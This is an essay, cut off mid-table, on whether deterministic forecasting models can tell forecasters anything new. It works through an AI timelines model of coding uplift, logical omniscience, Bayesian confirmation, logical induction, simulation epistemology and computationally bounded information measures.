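# Can a forecasting model that only computes the consequences of its inputs tell forecasters anything new?

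## What a forecasting model computes, and why it may seem to add nothing

A forecasting model is a procedure that turns assumptions about the present, and about how things change, into a prediction. Weather services run such models every day, economists use them to forecast growth and inflation, and a small number of researchers now build artificial intelligence (AI) timelines models, which estimate when AI will reach particular levels of ability.

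A model's *inputs* are the numbers someone puts into it, whether measured or guessed. Its *structure* is the set of equations that turn the inputs into an answer, the *output*. The structure is an assumption too, because the modeller could have chosen other equations. A model is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output, as in an ordinary spreadsheet.

The inputs and the structure therefore determine the output before the model runs, so it may seem odd that running it could be useful. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996) asked how a simulation could teach people something they did not already know. He granted the sceptic's main point, that a simulation is no better than the assumptions behind it, and one of his examples supports the sceptic's case. After the Second World War, the economist A. W. Phillips built the Moniac,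 a hydraulic machine that simulated a Keynesian economy. Simon thought it was a useful teaching tool, but that it yielded nothing a person could not readily get from a few equations of the same theory.

Simon answered that all correct reasoning is tautology, but "only God can make direct use of that fact". Everyone else has to work out the consequences slowly and makes mistakes along the way. His main example was weather prediction, where physicists already know the basic equations and need the computer only to work through them. But the inputs to AI forecasts are partly guesses and the equations are open to dispute, so it takes more argument to show that forecasters can learn anything from the calculation.

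### A model small enough to work by hand

The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a large timelines model and revises it every few months. In August 2026, three of its members also described a much smaller model that needs only three inputs (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Both models forecast a milestone called the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful to the company after that point, but it could do without them more easily than without the AI.

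The group used to estimate when this milestone would arrive using the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of programming tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds at a given rate, often half the time. When Eli Lifland recorded the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the latest figure was about 14 hours. Nobody knows how long a time horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the required time horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him.

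So the small model instead uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 2x means they work twice as fast. Because an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, the model tracks uplift minus one, the part that AI adds. Its structure is a single assumption, that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a constant rate.

Kokotajlo's median guesses for the three inputs were these.

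- **Present uplift: 2x.** A METR study had found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR itself thought too low, since people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey inside Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gave an average of 4x. Kokotajlo also had a private estimate of 1.7x from another researcher, for AI research work as a whole.
- **Doubling time of uplift minus one: 5 months.** Anthropic's staff surveys had moved from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The part above one therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, or twelvefold, which means a doubling about every two months. The later survey concerned an unusually strong model, and correcting for that stretches the figure to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo went up to five partly out of deference to colleagues who felt that growth was slower.
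- **Uplift at the automated coder milestone: 20x.** The number is high because, as Lifland explains in the interview, an AI that can replace programmers entirely will probably be much better than they are at most of the work. The group's large model gives 32x. Kokotajlo shaded this down because that model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

If all of this is right, how many months away is the milestone? Readers may want to choose a number before going on. An estimate of the final quantity made this way, without a model, is a *direct judgement*.

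Now the calculation. Write u for present uplift, d for the doubling time and U for uplift at the milestone. After t months, uplift minus one equals (u − 1) × 2^(t/d). Setting that equal to U − 1 and solving for t gives

waiting time = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the fraction is 19/1. The base-2 logarithm of 19 is about 4.25, so uplift minus one has to double about 4.25 times, which takes about 21 months at five months per doubling. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues report for these inputs. Repeated doubling gives the same result without logarithms. Every five months, uplift minus one doubles, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so uplift goes from 2 to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33, and it passes 20 shortly after the twentieth month.

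Simpler calculations are quite inaccurate. Doubling the whole uplift, instead of only the part above one, gives under 17 months. Assuming that uplift keeps rising by one every five months, as it does in the first five, gives 90 months. The formula also shows which disagreements about the inputs matter. Moving the milestone from 20x to 32x adds only three and a half months, while starting from METR's 1.04x instead of 2x more than doubles the wait, to about 44 months.

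### Nothing came in from outside

Nobody observed anything between the guess and the answer. The inputs already contained the answer, in the sense that anyone who accepts the three numbers and the constant doubling but denies that the wait is about 21 months contradicts themselves.

The forecasters later changed their minds in the ordinary way, by learning a new fact about the world. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI itself accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7x. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had given that a chance below 4%, and they shortened their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect that a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, will probably arrive in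 2027. The May 2028 date is therefore out of date as a forecast, but it still works as an example. Reaching that date in August took no new fact, only arithmetic on the three guesses Kokotajlo had written down.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The example uses single numbers, but forecasters are rarely sure of their inputs. They often enter a probability distribution for each input, then run the model many times on random draws from those distributions, which produces a spread of dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this method, called Monte Carlo simulation, to represent uncertainty. Nobody knows in advance which values will be drawn, and in this respect the method looks like an experiment. The puzzle might therefore seem to arise only when the inputs are single numbers.

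Paul Humphreys placed Monte Carlo methods in a middle ground between experiment and numerical calculation. Beisbart and Norton (2012) reject this view in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, arguing that we can gain knowledge of the world only by discovery or inference. Discovery requires contact with the thing itself, as when Robert Millikan watched charged oil drops to find the charge of the electron. Inference transforms knowledge that somebody already has. A Monte Carlo simulation has no contact with the system it is about, so its results must come from its assumptions by inference.

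Their example is the area of a quarter circle of radius one, which is π/4, or about 0.7854. One can estimate it by averaging the height of the curve at random points. In one of their runs, 100 random points gave 0.816, 1,000 gave 0.796 and 10,000 gave 0.785. A run from a different starting value gave different estimates but approached the same number. The random points are a way to calculate a number that geometry already determines, and they add no information about circles.

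The same goes for the uplift model. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be four months or six, with the other two inputs as before. The wait is then equally likely to be about 17 months or about 25, which we can work out without any random draws. A thousand draws would split roughly evenly between the two, and any departure from an even split would be due to chance in the sampling, not to anything about AI. When all three inputs have smooth distributions, nobody can list every case, so sampling is the practical way to get an answer. But the input distributions and the equations already determine the distribution that sampling approximates, so the random draws make the output harder to foresee without adding any evidence.

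Beisbart and Norton write that inference can give people new knowledge simply because nobody knew the result beforehand, so they do not conclude that simulations are useless.

### The argument in four premises

The *joint implication* of several beliefs is something they entail together but none entails alone. Kokotajlo's 2028 date, for example, follows only from all three inputs and the growth assumption taken together.

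1. The forecaster has beliefs about the inputs.
2. The forecaster cannot work out the joint implication of those beliefs unaided.
3. The model computes it correctly.
4. The forecaster accepts the model's structure.

Therefore the output is news to the forecaster.

The first premise requires beliefs, which need not amount to knowledge. This matters because the AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its large model rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The premise does fail if forecasters pick inputs to reach a date they already had in mind, because the output is then a belief they already held. The AI Futures Project reports that its authors tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, but admits that Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his own uplift numbers. He had been more careful with one input to the group's large model,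 writing down how much harder he thought very long tasks were than short ones without knowing what his answers would imply for the growth of time horizons.

On the second premise, Kokotajlo says explicitly, "I didn't do the math in my head". He guessed the parameters, and then the group calculated the result. A numerate person could work out four and a quarter doublings mentally, but a result that someone could have worked out and hadn't is still new to them. In the large model, which includes feedback from AI progress to AI research, nobody could do the calculation unaided. Only a reasoner who sees every consequence of every belief, whom philosophers call logically omniscient, would learn nothing in either case.

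A few lines of arithmetic confirm the third premise for the small model, but the premise can fail for larger ones. The research group Epoch AI warns that GATE, its economic model of AI automation, has so many parameters that errors in the numerical optimisation make its results unreliable in some ranges.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, even for the people who built the model. Lifland and colleagues call constant doubling the best simple assumption, but they expect uplift to grow somewhat faster. In their large model, the doubling time shrinks as the milestone approaches. They accept the small model's structure as an approximation, so they can accept May 2028 only as an approximation too.

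### A weak conclusion and a strong one

"The output is news" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the forecaster learns that *if* these inputs and this structure are right, *then* the automated coder arrives in about 21 months. Epoch AI describes GATE's predictions this way, as conditional forecasts that depend on the specification and the parameter values. A person can learn from such a forecast without believing any of the inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where visitors enter their own parameters and see how the results change, and a visitor who thinks every setting is absurd still learns what follows from it. Some of the conditions can be easy to overlook. The AI Futures Project's forecasts of August 2026 are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

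The four premises do not by themselves establish the strong conclusion that the forecaster should now change their forecast. Someone who was confident that automated coders were ten years away, and who then sees the result of 21 months, learns that their beliefs are inconsistent. Logic alone does not determine which belief to give up. They could move the date, decide that five months was too short a doubling time, or stop believing in constant doubling.

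In practice, forecasters distinguish a model's output from their *all-things-considered forecast*, which is their final view after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Kokotajlo's median that August was November 2027. This was six months earlier than the three-input model's date because he mostly followed the large model. Brendan Halstead's version of the large model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

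The familiar objection to all such models is "garbage in, garbage out". An output is no better than its inputs, and here many of the inputs are guesses. This is a serious objection to the strong conclusion, but it doesn't affect the weak one, because a conditional can be true even when its "if" clause is doubtful. Simon makes the same reservation about a coloured chart of the economy that hung in his father's study during the Depression. One could use it to trace the effects of an economic measure from one part of the system to the next, "provided the theory was right".

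## Logical omniscience and what a person can learn from a calculation

Nobody can work out everything their beliefs jointly imply, and the second premise of the argument relies on this. But the standard theories of knowledge and probability describe reasoners who can. This idealisation, called logical omniscience, follows from how the theories represent knowledge and uncertainty, so it is hard to remove without changing other parts of the theories.

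### Knowledge as a set of open possibilities

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, in 1962. In this approach, a person knows something when they have ruled out every possibility in which it is false. Suppose someone has learned only that at least one of two claims, p and q, is true. *Imagine the Possibilities* (Jago, 2006) describes the three kinds of possible world that remain: those where only p is true, those where only q is true, and those where both are. If the person then learns that p is false, only the second kind remains, so they know q without anyone telling them.

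The same thing happens with any consequence, however remote. If a person knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, then both are true in every world they have not ruled out. So ψ is true in all those worlds, and they know ψ. Logicians say knowledge is *closed* under consequence. Since logical truths hold in every world, everybody knows all of them, including the ones nobody has proved.

Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's three inputs and the constant doubling has ruled out every world in which any of these fails. In all the remaining worlds, the automated coder arrives about 21 months after August 2026. The calculation rules out no more worlds, so on this account it cannot inform anybody.

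Jago thinks the account must be wrong, because people clearly learn from such consequences. In 1986 a friend told Andrew Wiles that Ken Ribet had proved a link between Fermat's Last Theorem and another conjecture. Such a link holds in every possible world if it holds at all, but Wiles was "electrified" and went on to prove the theorem. In June 1902, when the second volume of Gottlob Frege's book was already in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms for arithmetic contradicted each other.

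Engineers use model checkers, programs that go through every state a design can reach, to look for faults such as two users getting into the same account at once. The engineers wrote the design, and it already determines whether such a fault can happen, but the checks still often turn up flaws they did not expect.

In 1975 Hintikka suggested a way to avoid logical omniscience. The worlds that a person has not ruled out may include "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". A world in which Kokotajlo's assumptions are all correct and the wait is 40 months is one of these, and it is not ruled out until someone does the arithmetic. This suggestion requires a rule for which contradictions count as hidden. If all of them did, a person could know that p and q are both true without knowing p, and if none did, logical omniscience would return. Any sensible rule between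 these extremes has to depend on how hard a contradiction is for a particular person to find, which logic alone cannot determine.

### Why an ideal Bayesian learns nothing

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, which a rational person revises as evidence comes in. But the ordinary rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, so a person whose beliefs follow those rules cannot learn anything from a calculation.

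Let A stand for a model's inputs and structure taken together, and C for its output. If A entails C, then "A and not C" is a contradiction and has probability 0. Therefore

P(A) = P(A and C) + P(A and not C) = P(A and C) ≤ P(C).

A consequence is never less probable than the assumptions that entail it, taken together. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of four claims: present uplift is at least 2x, the doubling time is at most five months, the automated coder milestone needs at most 20x uplift, and uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. The chance that at least one is false is at most four times 10%, or 40%, so the chance that all four are true is at least 60%. Together they entail that the automated coder arrives within 22 months, so the forecaster must give that at least 60% too. Giving it 20% would break the rules of probability, though none of the five numbers looks odd by itself.

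An ideal Bayesian never makes this mistake, and so has nothing to correct. What a correct calculation establishes is the statement "A entails C". Call it R. As a logical truth, R has probability 1 before anyone calculates anything. To learn R is to replace the probability of each hypothesis H by its probability given R, which is

P(H | R) = P(H and R) / P(R) = P(H) / 1 = P(H).

The middle step holds because R cannot be false, so "H and R" is exactly as probable as H. Learning R therefore leaves the probability of any H unchanged. A reasoner who had doubts about the computer could still learn something from the number on the screen, but only about the computer.

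### Betting on a digit of pi

L. J. Savage, who helped build this theory of probability, was uneasy about it. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth. But only one digit is consistent with the definition of π, so the theory requires a probability of 1 for that digit and 0 for the rest. To comply, the person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more money than they could win. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the time and effort of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

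The person who says one tenth is being reasonable. Suppose they will buy or sell any of ten tickets at 10 cents each, one for each possible digit, and the ticket for the correct digit pays a dollar. All ten tickets together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so nobody can guarantee a profit by combining them, and only an opponent who has worked out the digit can guarantee one at all.

Ian Hacking's reply in the same issue of the journal, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), replaced logical possibility with a personal kind, in which something is possible for a person if they do not know it to be false. A person can know p, and know that p implies q, but not know q because they have never drawn the inference. Their probabilities have to be consistent only with what they have realised. A calculation then rules out a possibility, much as an observation does, and changes the probabilities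 of the others. The drawback is that the theory is now so weak that a forecaster who never draws a conclusion satisfies it as well as one who checks everything.

### Probabilities that change through thinking

The statistician I. J. Good used the term *dynamic probability* for a probability that can change through thinking alone, with no new evidence about the world. His main example, in *Dynamic Probability, Computer Chess, and the Measurement of Knowledge* (1977), was chess. The rules and the position on the board determine whether White can force a win, but nobody can follow every line of play to the end, so a player might reasonably put the chance at 60%. Ten minutes later, with no piece moved, the player sees a queen sacrifice that leads to mate and raises the probability to almost 100%.

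Good's idea also partly answers Savage. A chess program should keep analysing a position only while more analysis is likely to change its assessment, for example in the middle of an exchange of pieces. The value of thinking then depends on how much a judgement is likely to change, which a player can estimate before knowing the direction of the change. The small uplift model takes a minute to work through, so doing so is worthwhile for a forecaster who cares about the date, even if the answer will probably be close to their guess.

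### Learning that a theory explains something already known

Daniel Garber came to the same difficulty from the history of science. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly further each century than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than fifty years when Albert Einstein showed, in November 1915, that general relativity accounts for it. Physicists took his result as strong support for general relativity. But if the evidence E is already certain, it cannot raise the probability of a theory T, because P(T | E) then equals P(T). The philosopher Clark Glymour made this objection in 1980. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which adds to Garber's solution, Jeffrey describes the problem as one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

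In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber argued that Einstein learned in 1915 that T entails E, not E itself. Garber therefore added sentences such as "T entails E" to the reasoner's language and treated each as a unit with no internal structure. The only rule for these sentences is that a reasoner certain of both T and "T entails E" must also be certain of E. Otherwise, the reasoner can give them any probability, as with a sentence about tomorrow's weather.

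Suppose a physicist gives T a probability of 20%. A true theory of gravity ought to account for Mercury, so the physicist thinks there is an 80% chance that T entails E if T is true, but only a 40% chance if T is false. The probability that T entails E is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48. Deriving E from T raises the probability of T to 0.16/0.48, or 33%, so the physicist has gained support for the theory from mathematics.

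Garber showed that a reasoner can consistently have probabilities like these, not that everyone should. His reasoner is also still omniscient about the simplest part of logic, which deals with "and", "or" and "not". But forecasters can use the same device: they can treat "these assumptions imply an automated coder before 2029" as an open question, give it a probability and learn the answer. Discovering that the same assumptions also imply a wildly wrong level of uplift for 2024 would count against those assumptions.

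### Prices that no fast trader can beat

Hacking and Garber allow people to be uncertain about logic but offer little guidance on what kind of uncertainty is reasonable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues proposed a standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their idea resembles the observation that only a better calculator can beat Savage's bettor.

The *logical induction criterion* is a condition on a market that publishes new prices for mathematical statements every day. A ticket for a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so its price works as a probability. A separate process slowly lists the theorems it has proved. Each trader buys and sells tickets by following a fixed strategy. The strategy has to be efficient, which means roughly that the time needed to compute each day's trades does not grow too fast as the days go by. A trader exploits the market if its possible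 winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The market satisfies the criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

This condition implies that the price of each statement settles down in the long run and that the final prices obey the ordinary laws of probability. It also implies that if an efficient method generates an endless list of theorems, the market eventually prices each one near a dollar on the day it comes up, even if the proofs take much longer to find. If a sequence of digits looks random to every efficient trader, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Savage's bettor would have given the same price, which here is correct rather than a failure to comply with the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets the condition, though it is far too slow to use.

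All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market that satisfies the criterion will still satisfy it if its prices are changed, by any computable means, on any finite number of days, so its prices could be absurd for the first million days. The theory doesn't assure a forecaster who has one afternoon to think about AI timelines that their judgement will be any good by evening. Still, it removes a reason for thinking that uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs must be a confusion, because it provides a precise standard that such uncertainty can meet, and under that standard prices change as proofs come in.

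### Do simulations give new knowledge?

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem with computer simulation. Simon's remark that only God can make direct use of a tautology applies to the easier case, where scientists know the basic laws and only need a way to work out what follows from them. He was more interested in whether a simulation can help when people know little about the laws, as with AI progress.

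Simon argued that such a model can tell us something new, because people seldom want to predict a system in every detail. We can work out how reliable a machine will be from how often its parts fail and how they connect, without knowing whether the parts are relays, transistors or neurons. Chemists likewise understood a great deal about matter before they had a theory of atoms. The three-input uplift model similarly leaves out how AI tools help programmers. But Simon's examples work because the behaviour of the whole depends on only a few properties of the parts. Whether the same is true of coding uplift is a factual question about AI companies that we can't settle by running the model.

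He also gave the example of early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. Their designers understood the components, but "most predictions of performance were startlingly inaccurate", and the designers had to build the systems and watch them. The errors were not purely failures to draw conclusions, because the designers also had to guess how people would use the machines. John von Neumann noticed a clearer case, in which physicists ran experiments because deriving the results was harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), he pointed out that they were performing many difficult experiments merely to find facts that should in principle follow from theory.

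Claus Beisbart, John Norton's co-author on Monte Carlo simulations, makes a similar case for deterministic simulations in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (2012). He holds that a run of a simulation is an argument. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling by a thread while someone keeps pushing it. The program divides time into short steps, and at each step it computes the new angle from the old angle and speed, and the new speed from the old speed and the forces. The premises of the argument are the starting angle, the starting speed and the two updating rules, and the conclusion is the list of later positions. Each step takes only school arithmetic, but for some values the motion is chaotic and no formula gives the answer, so the only way to reach the conclusion is to go through the steps.

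Beisbart has to adjust this slightly because computers round numbers. A machine that adds ten billion and one ten-billionth may return ten billion, so the scientist can conclude only that the gum is approximately where the program puts it. He also holds that the scientist and the computer reason through the argument together, as a person does with a pocket calculator to work out 134 × 4.5. Someone could do all of it without the machine in principle, but not in practice.

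Beisbart argues in a footnote that an argument can give new knowledge even if its premises already contain the conclusion. He finds it implausible that people know everything that follows from what they know, and says a conclusion can be new "in the sense that we did not believe it before". He adds that anyone who wants a stronger sense of "new" should explain what it is.

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, uses a stronger sense of "new". Knowledge is "genuinely new" for a person only if what they knew before did not already warrant it. Whatever their knowledge logically or mathematically entails counts as warranted. Someone who knows their height is 1.8 metres, their weight is 75.5 kilograms and how to calculate body mass index learns nothing genuinely new by calculating that theirs is about 23.3. By this standard, Kokotajlo would have learned nothing genuinely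 new from the 21 months even if his inputs had been established facts.

Parker wants to show that simulations can pass even this test. Her example is Jane, a layperson who looks up the forecast for tomorrow's temperature. Jane has never seen the weather observations that went into the forecast, so nothing she already knew entailed the answer. For her, the forecast is evidence that other people have evidence about tomorrow's temperature. Readers of an AI timelines forecast are in a similar position, except that Jane can consult a website that compares how accurate weather forecasts have been, and no timelines model has a comparable record.

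The strict standard seems natural in the body mass index example because the arithmetic is so easy. By the same standard, Wiles learned nothing new from the years he spent on his proof, provided he already knew the axioms. It is fine to have a term for what a person's knowledge already supports, but that term leaves out what the person found out, which the argument about forecasting models depends on.

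### Two kinds of surprise

The historian of economics Mary Morgan argued in 2005 that simulations cannot surprise people in the way experiments can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Parke disagreed. She argued that simulations often surprise the people who run them, because they cannot foresee every result of a computation and have not always written all the code themselves. Adrian Currie then defended Morgan by distinguishing two kinds of surprise. He argued that one kind comes from bringing theoretical knowledge into contact with the world, which experiments do and simulations do not. Currie also defines surprise without reference to anyone's feelings, as a quality whose attainment is genuine progress in knowledge.

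Currie's distinction fits the forecasters' experience. METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic contradicted their expectations, which no rerun of the August model could have done. But a forecaster who expected a wait of 40 months and calculates 21 also learns that 40 months does not fit their assumptions.

Parke gives two explanations for surprise, and only one of them supports the argument. The other is that a person who did not write the code may be surprised by an assumption in the model that nobody told them about, in which case they have learned what someone else believes. A visitor to Epoch AI's website who gets an unexpectedly early date should check for such an assumption before concluding that the date follows from their own beliefs.

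### What the argument view leaves out

In a chapter of *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* written with J. Schweer, Grünke examines the view that simulations are arguments. They accept most of it, agreeing that a simulation's output follows from its inputs as a conclusion follows from premises, and that long deductions can lead to new insights. But they deny that this explains how scientists gain knowledge of the world from simulations.

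One reason is validation, which means showing that a model represents its target well enough. Beisbart concedes that his account leaves this out, but replies that validation consists largely of further arguments. Grünke and Schweer object that experimenters also have to argue that their results apply beyond the laboratory, so the reply blurs the contrast with experiments that is central to the argument view. They also point out that scientists often run a simulation many times and infer a general pattern from the results, which is an inductive inference. If a hundred combinations of inputs all give a date before 2035 for the automated coder, another plausible combination could still give a later one.

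These are good objections to the claim that people can learn about the world from a simulation alone, but not to the weaker, conditional claim. Beisbart also states the result of a simulation in conditional form.

The third and fourth premises of the argument are that the model computes correctly and that its structure is acceptable. Grünke and Schweer cite Johannes Lenhard, who doubts that modellers can always check these separately, because they often adjust the same parameters both to make the computation work and to make the model fit reality. Margaret Morrison thinks they can still tell the two tasks apart. Separating them is hardly a problem in the small uplift model, since anyone can check the formula by hand before asking whether constant doubling is realistic.

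### From a syllogism to a feedback loop

People learn more from some calculations than from others with the same logical status, as we would expect if a conclusion is new to them because it is hard to work out.

All whales are mammals, and all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air. Someone who has both premises in mind learns almost nothing from the conclusion. But as Hacking observed, even a one-step inference can tell a person something new if they learned the premises years apart and never connected them. A short derivation can also be hard to find. Russell's objection to Frege takes only a couple of lines: the class of all classes that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Frege had worked with his axioms for years without seeing this contradiction.

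Even within a single answer, some parts are obvious in advance and others have to be worked out. For example, most people can see in a few seconds that 7,846 × 3,957 ends in 2, because 6 × 7 is 42, and that it is a little below 32 million, because rounding both numbers up gives 8,000 × 4,000. The full answer is 31,046,622. All eight digits follow from the same two numbers with the same certainty, but most people have to do the whole multiplication to learn the 4 and the 6 in the middle.

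The winning sacrifice in Good's chess position may be very hard to find, but a competent player can verify it once someone points it out. Other results are as hard to check as to discover. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer checked 1,936 configurations in more than 1,000 hours, and no mathematician could check the work by hand. Grünke and Schweer explain that the worry was less about the mathematics than about bugs in the program and faults in the machine. The small uplift model is like the chess sacrifice, because readers can confirm the 21 months for themselves. The AI Futures Project's large model is more like the map proof, and most people who learn something from it are also trusting the programmers.

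Intuition tends to be least reliable for models with feedback. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference for neighbours of its own colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even mild preferences produced completely segregated boards after several rounds. Each move changes the neighbourhood for the squares around it, which may then move as well. The rule is easy to follow, but it is hard to see from the rule that a slight preference will lead to complete segregation, just as a strong one will.

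A small change to the uplift model has a similar effect. Suppose that better AI speeds up AI research, so that each doubling of uplift minus one takes 10% less time than the doubling before. The first still takes five months, the second four and a half, and so on. This may look like a minor correction, and at first it is one. Uplift passes 20x after about 18 months, where the original model gives 21. But the time needed for n doublings is now

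5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which never reaches 50, however large n becomes. The assumption therefore implies infinite uplift in a little over four years. With constant doubling, uplift at that point would be 1,025x. Since infinite uplift is impossible, nobody can believe that the shortening goes on forever, and anyone who had assumed it would has to change something. A mathematician who recognises the sum as a geometric series will see all this at once. For most other people it takes a calculation.

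## Measuring information for someone with limited computing power

The standard measure of information in the theory Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 doesn't depend on how hard a conclusion is to reach. It is the same for someone who sees at a glance what a geometric series adds up to and someone who has to add the terms. By that measure, the sceptic's claim that a model adds nothing to its inputs can be proved mathematically.

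### What processing cannot add

Suppose forecasters pay a penalty that depends on the probability they gave to what actually happened. If that probability was q, the penalty is log₂(1/q) bits. Someone who said 50% pays one bit, someone who said 25% pays two, and someone who was certain and right pays nothing. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity W, written H(W), is the average penalty for a forecaster who knows only how often each value of W occurs. H(W | X) is the average penalty for one who also sees some data X and makes the best possible use of it. The *mutual information* between X and W is the difference:

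I(X;W) = H(W) − H(W | X).

This quantity is how much X can improve a forecast of W. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) treats it as a limit on forecasting, meaning that no method using only X can cut the average penalty by more than this amount.

In the uplift example, W is the date when the automated coder arrives. X is everything Kokotajlo had to go on in August 2026, including the surveys, his hunches and the assumption of constant doubling. The model is a function f, and its output f(X) is May 2028. According to the *data processing inequality*, no such function can increase the information about W:

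I(f(X);W) ≤ I(X;W).

The proof takes a few lines. The information in two things together is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds for someone who already has the first. We can count the information that X and f(X) together carry about W in either order:

I(X;W) + I(f(X);W | X) = I(f(X);W) + I(X;W | f(X)).

The second term on the left is zero, because X determines f(X). The second term on the right cannot be negative. So I(X;W) is at least as large as I(f(X);W).

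By this measure, a model's output can contain at most as much information about W as its inputs X. As Catt notes, it contains that much only if it keeps everything in X that bears on W, and most models discard something. For example, if uplift minus one doubles every five months, going from 2x to 20x takes as long as going from 3x to 39x, because uplift minus one grows nineteenfold in both cases. Someone who sees only the date cannot tell which inputs produced it, and the difference would matter if the growth rate turned out not to be constant.

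A similar result holds without probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The information that x and y share is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the length saved by describing them together. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that processing x with a program f can increase the shared information by at most K(f), up to a constant. The K(f) term accounts for information in the program itself, which can be new to someone who did not write it. Kokotajlo had already accepted the small model's equations, so for him they were part of X.

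### An observer who cannot use everything in X

The proof depends on the claim that anyone who has X already has f(X). This is true only of an observer who can do any calculation instantly and effortlessly. Real observers can have X without being able to work out f(X), which is why encryption works.

To send the number 5 with a toy version of RSA, a widely used encryption method, the sender cubes it to get 125, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 26. The cubing and the 33 are public. An eavesdropper can cube every number from 0 to 32 and will find that only 5 leaves a remainder of 26, so the encrypted message contains exactly as much information as the original. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can try every message. The recipient has a shortcut, which here is to raise 26 to the seventh power, divide by 33 and take the remainder. Working out the seven from the public numbers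 means factoring 33, which is easy only because 33 is small.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use RSA encryption to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for real observers. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, but a person can predict far more from the unencrypted message.

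Their alternative starts with a set V of prediction rules that a particular observer is able to use. Each rule turns what the observer sees into probabilities for W. H_V(W | X) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V achieves with X, and H_V(W) is the lowest that any achieves without it. *Predictive V-information* is the difference:

I_V(X → W) = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X).

Predictive V-information measures how much X can improve the predictions of an observer who can only use the prediction rules in a set V. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer can always ignore X. If V contains every possible rule, it equals mutual information. Logical induction also uses a standard that depends on what a limited reasoner can do, since its market only has to avoid being exploited by traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

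The simplest example uses two fair coin flips, A and B, recorded as 0 or 1. Let W be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An ideal observer who sees both flips knows W for certain, so the mutual information between the flips and W is one bit. A second observer can base a prediction on either flip but not on the two together. Whichever flip they use, and whatever its value, W is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so their best prediction is 50%. That prediction has a log loss of one bit, the same as if they had seen neither flip, so their usable information is zero.

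Suppose a machine computes the exclusive-or of A and B and shows them the answer. They can use a single bit, so their penalty falls to zero and their usable information rises to one bit, even though the machine made no observation and its output follows entirely from A and B.

No further calculation could raise the figure above one bit. As long as the observer can state the correct overall odds for W, usable information cannot exceed mutual information. The data processing inequality still sets the upper limit, but calculation can bring an observer with limited computing power closer to it.

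Exclusive-or is an extreme case because neither flip alone reveals anything about the result, whereas a single input to a forecast usually reveals something. Suppose uplift is now 2x and doubles at a constant rate, but the doubling time is either four or six months and the milestone is either 20x or 50x. The waits are then as follows:

| Doubling time | Milestone at 20x | Milestone at 50x |
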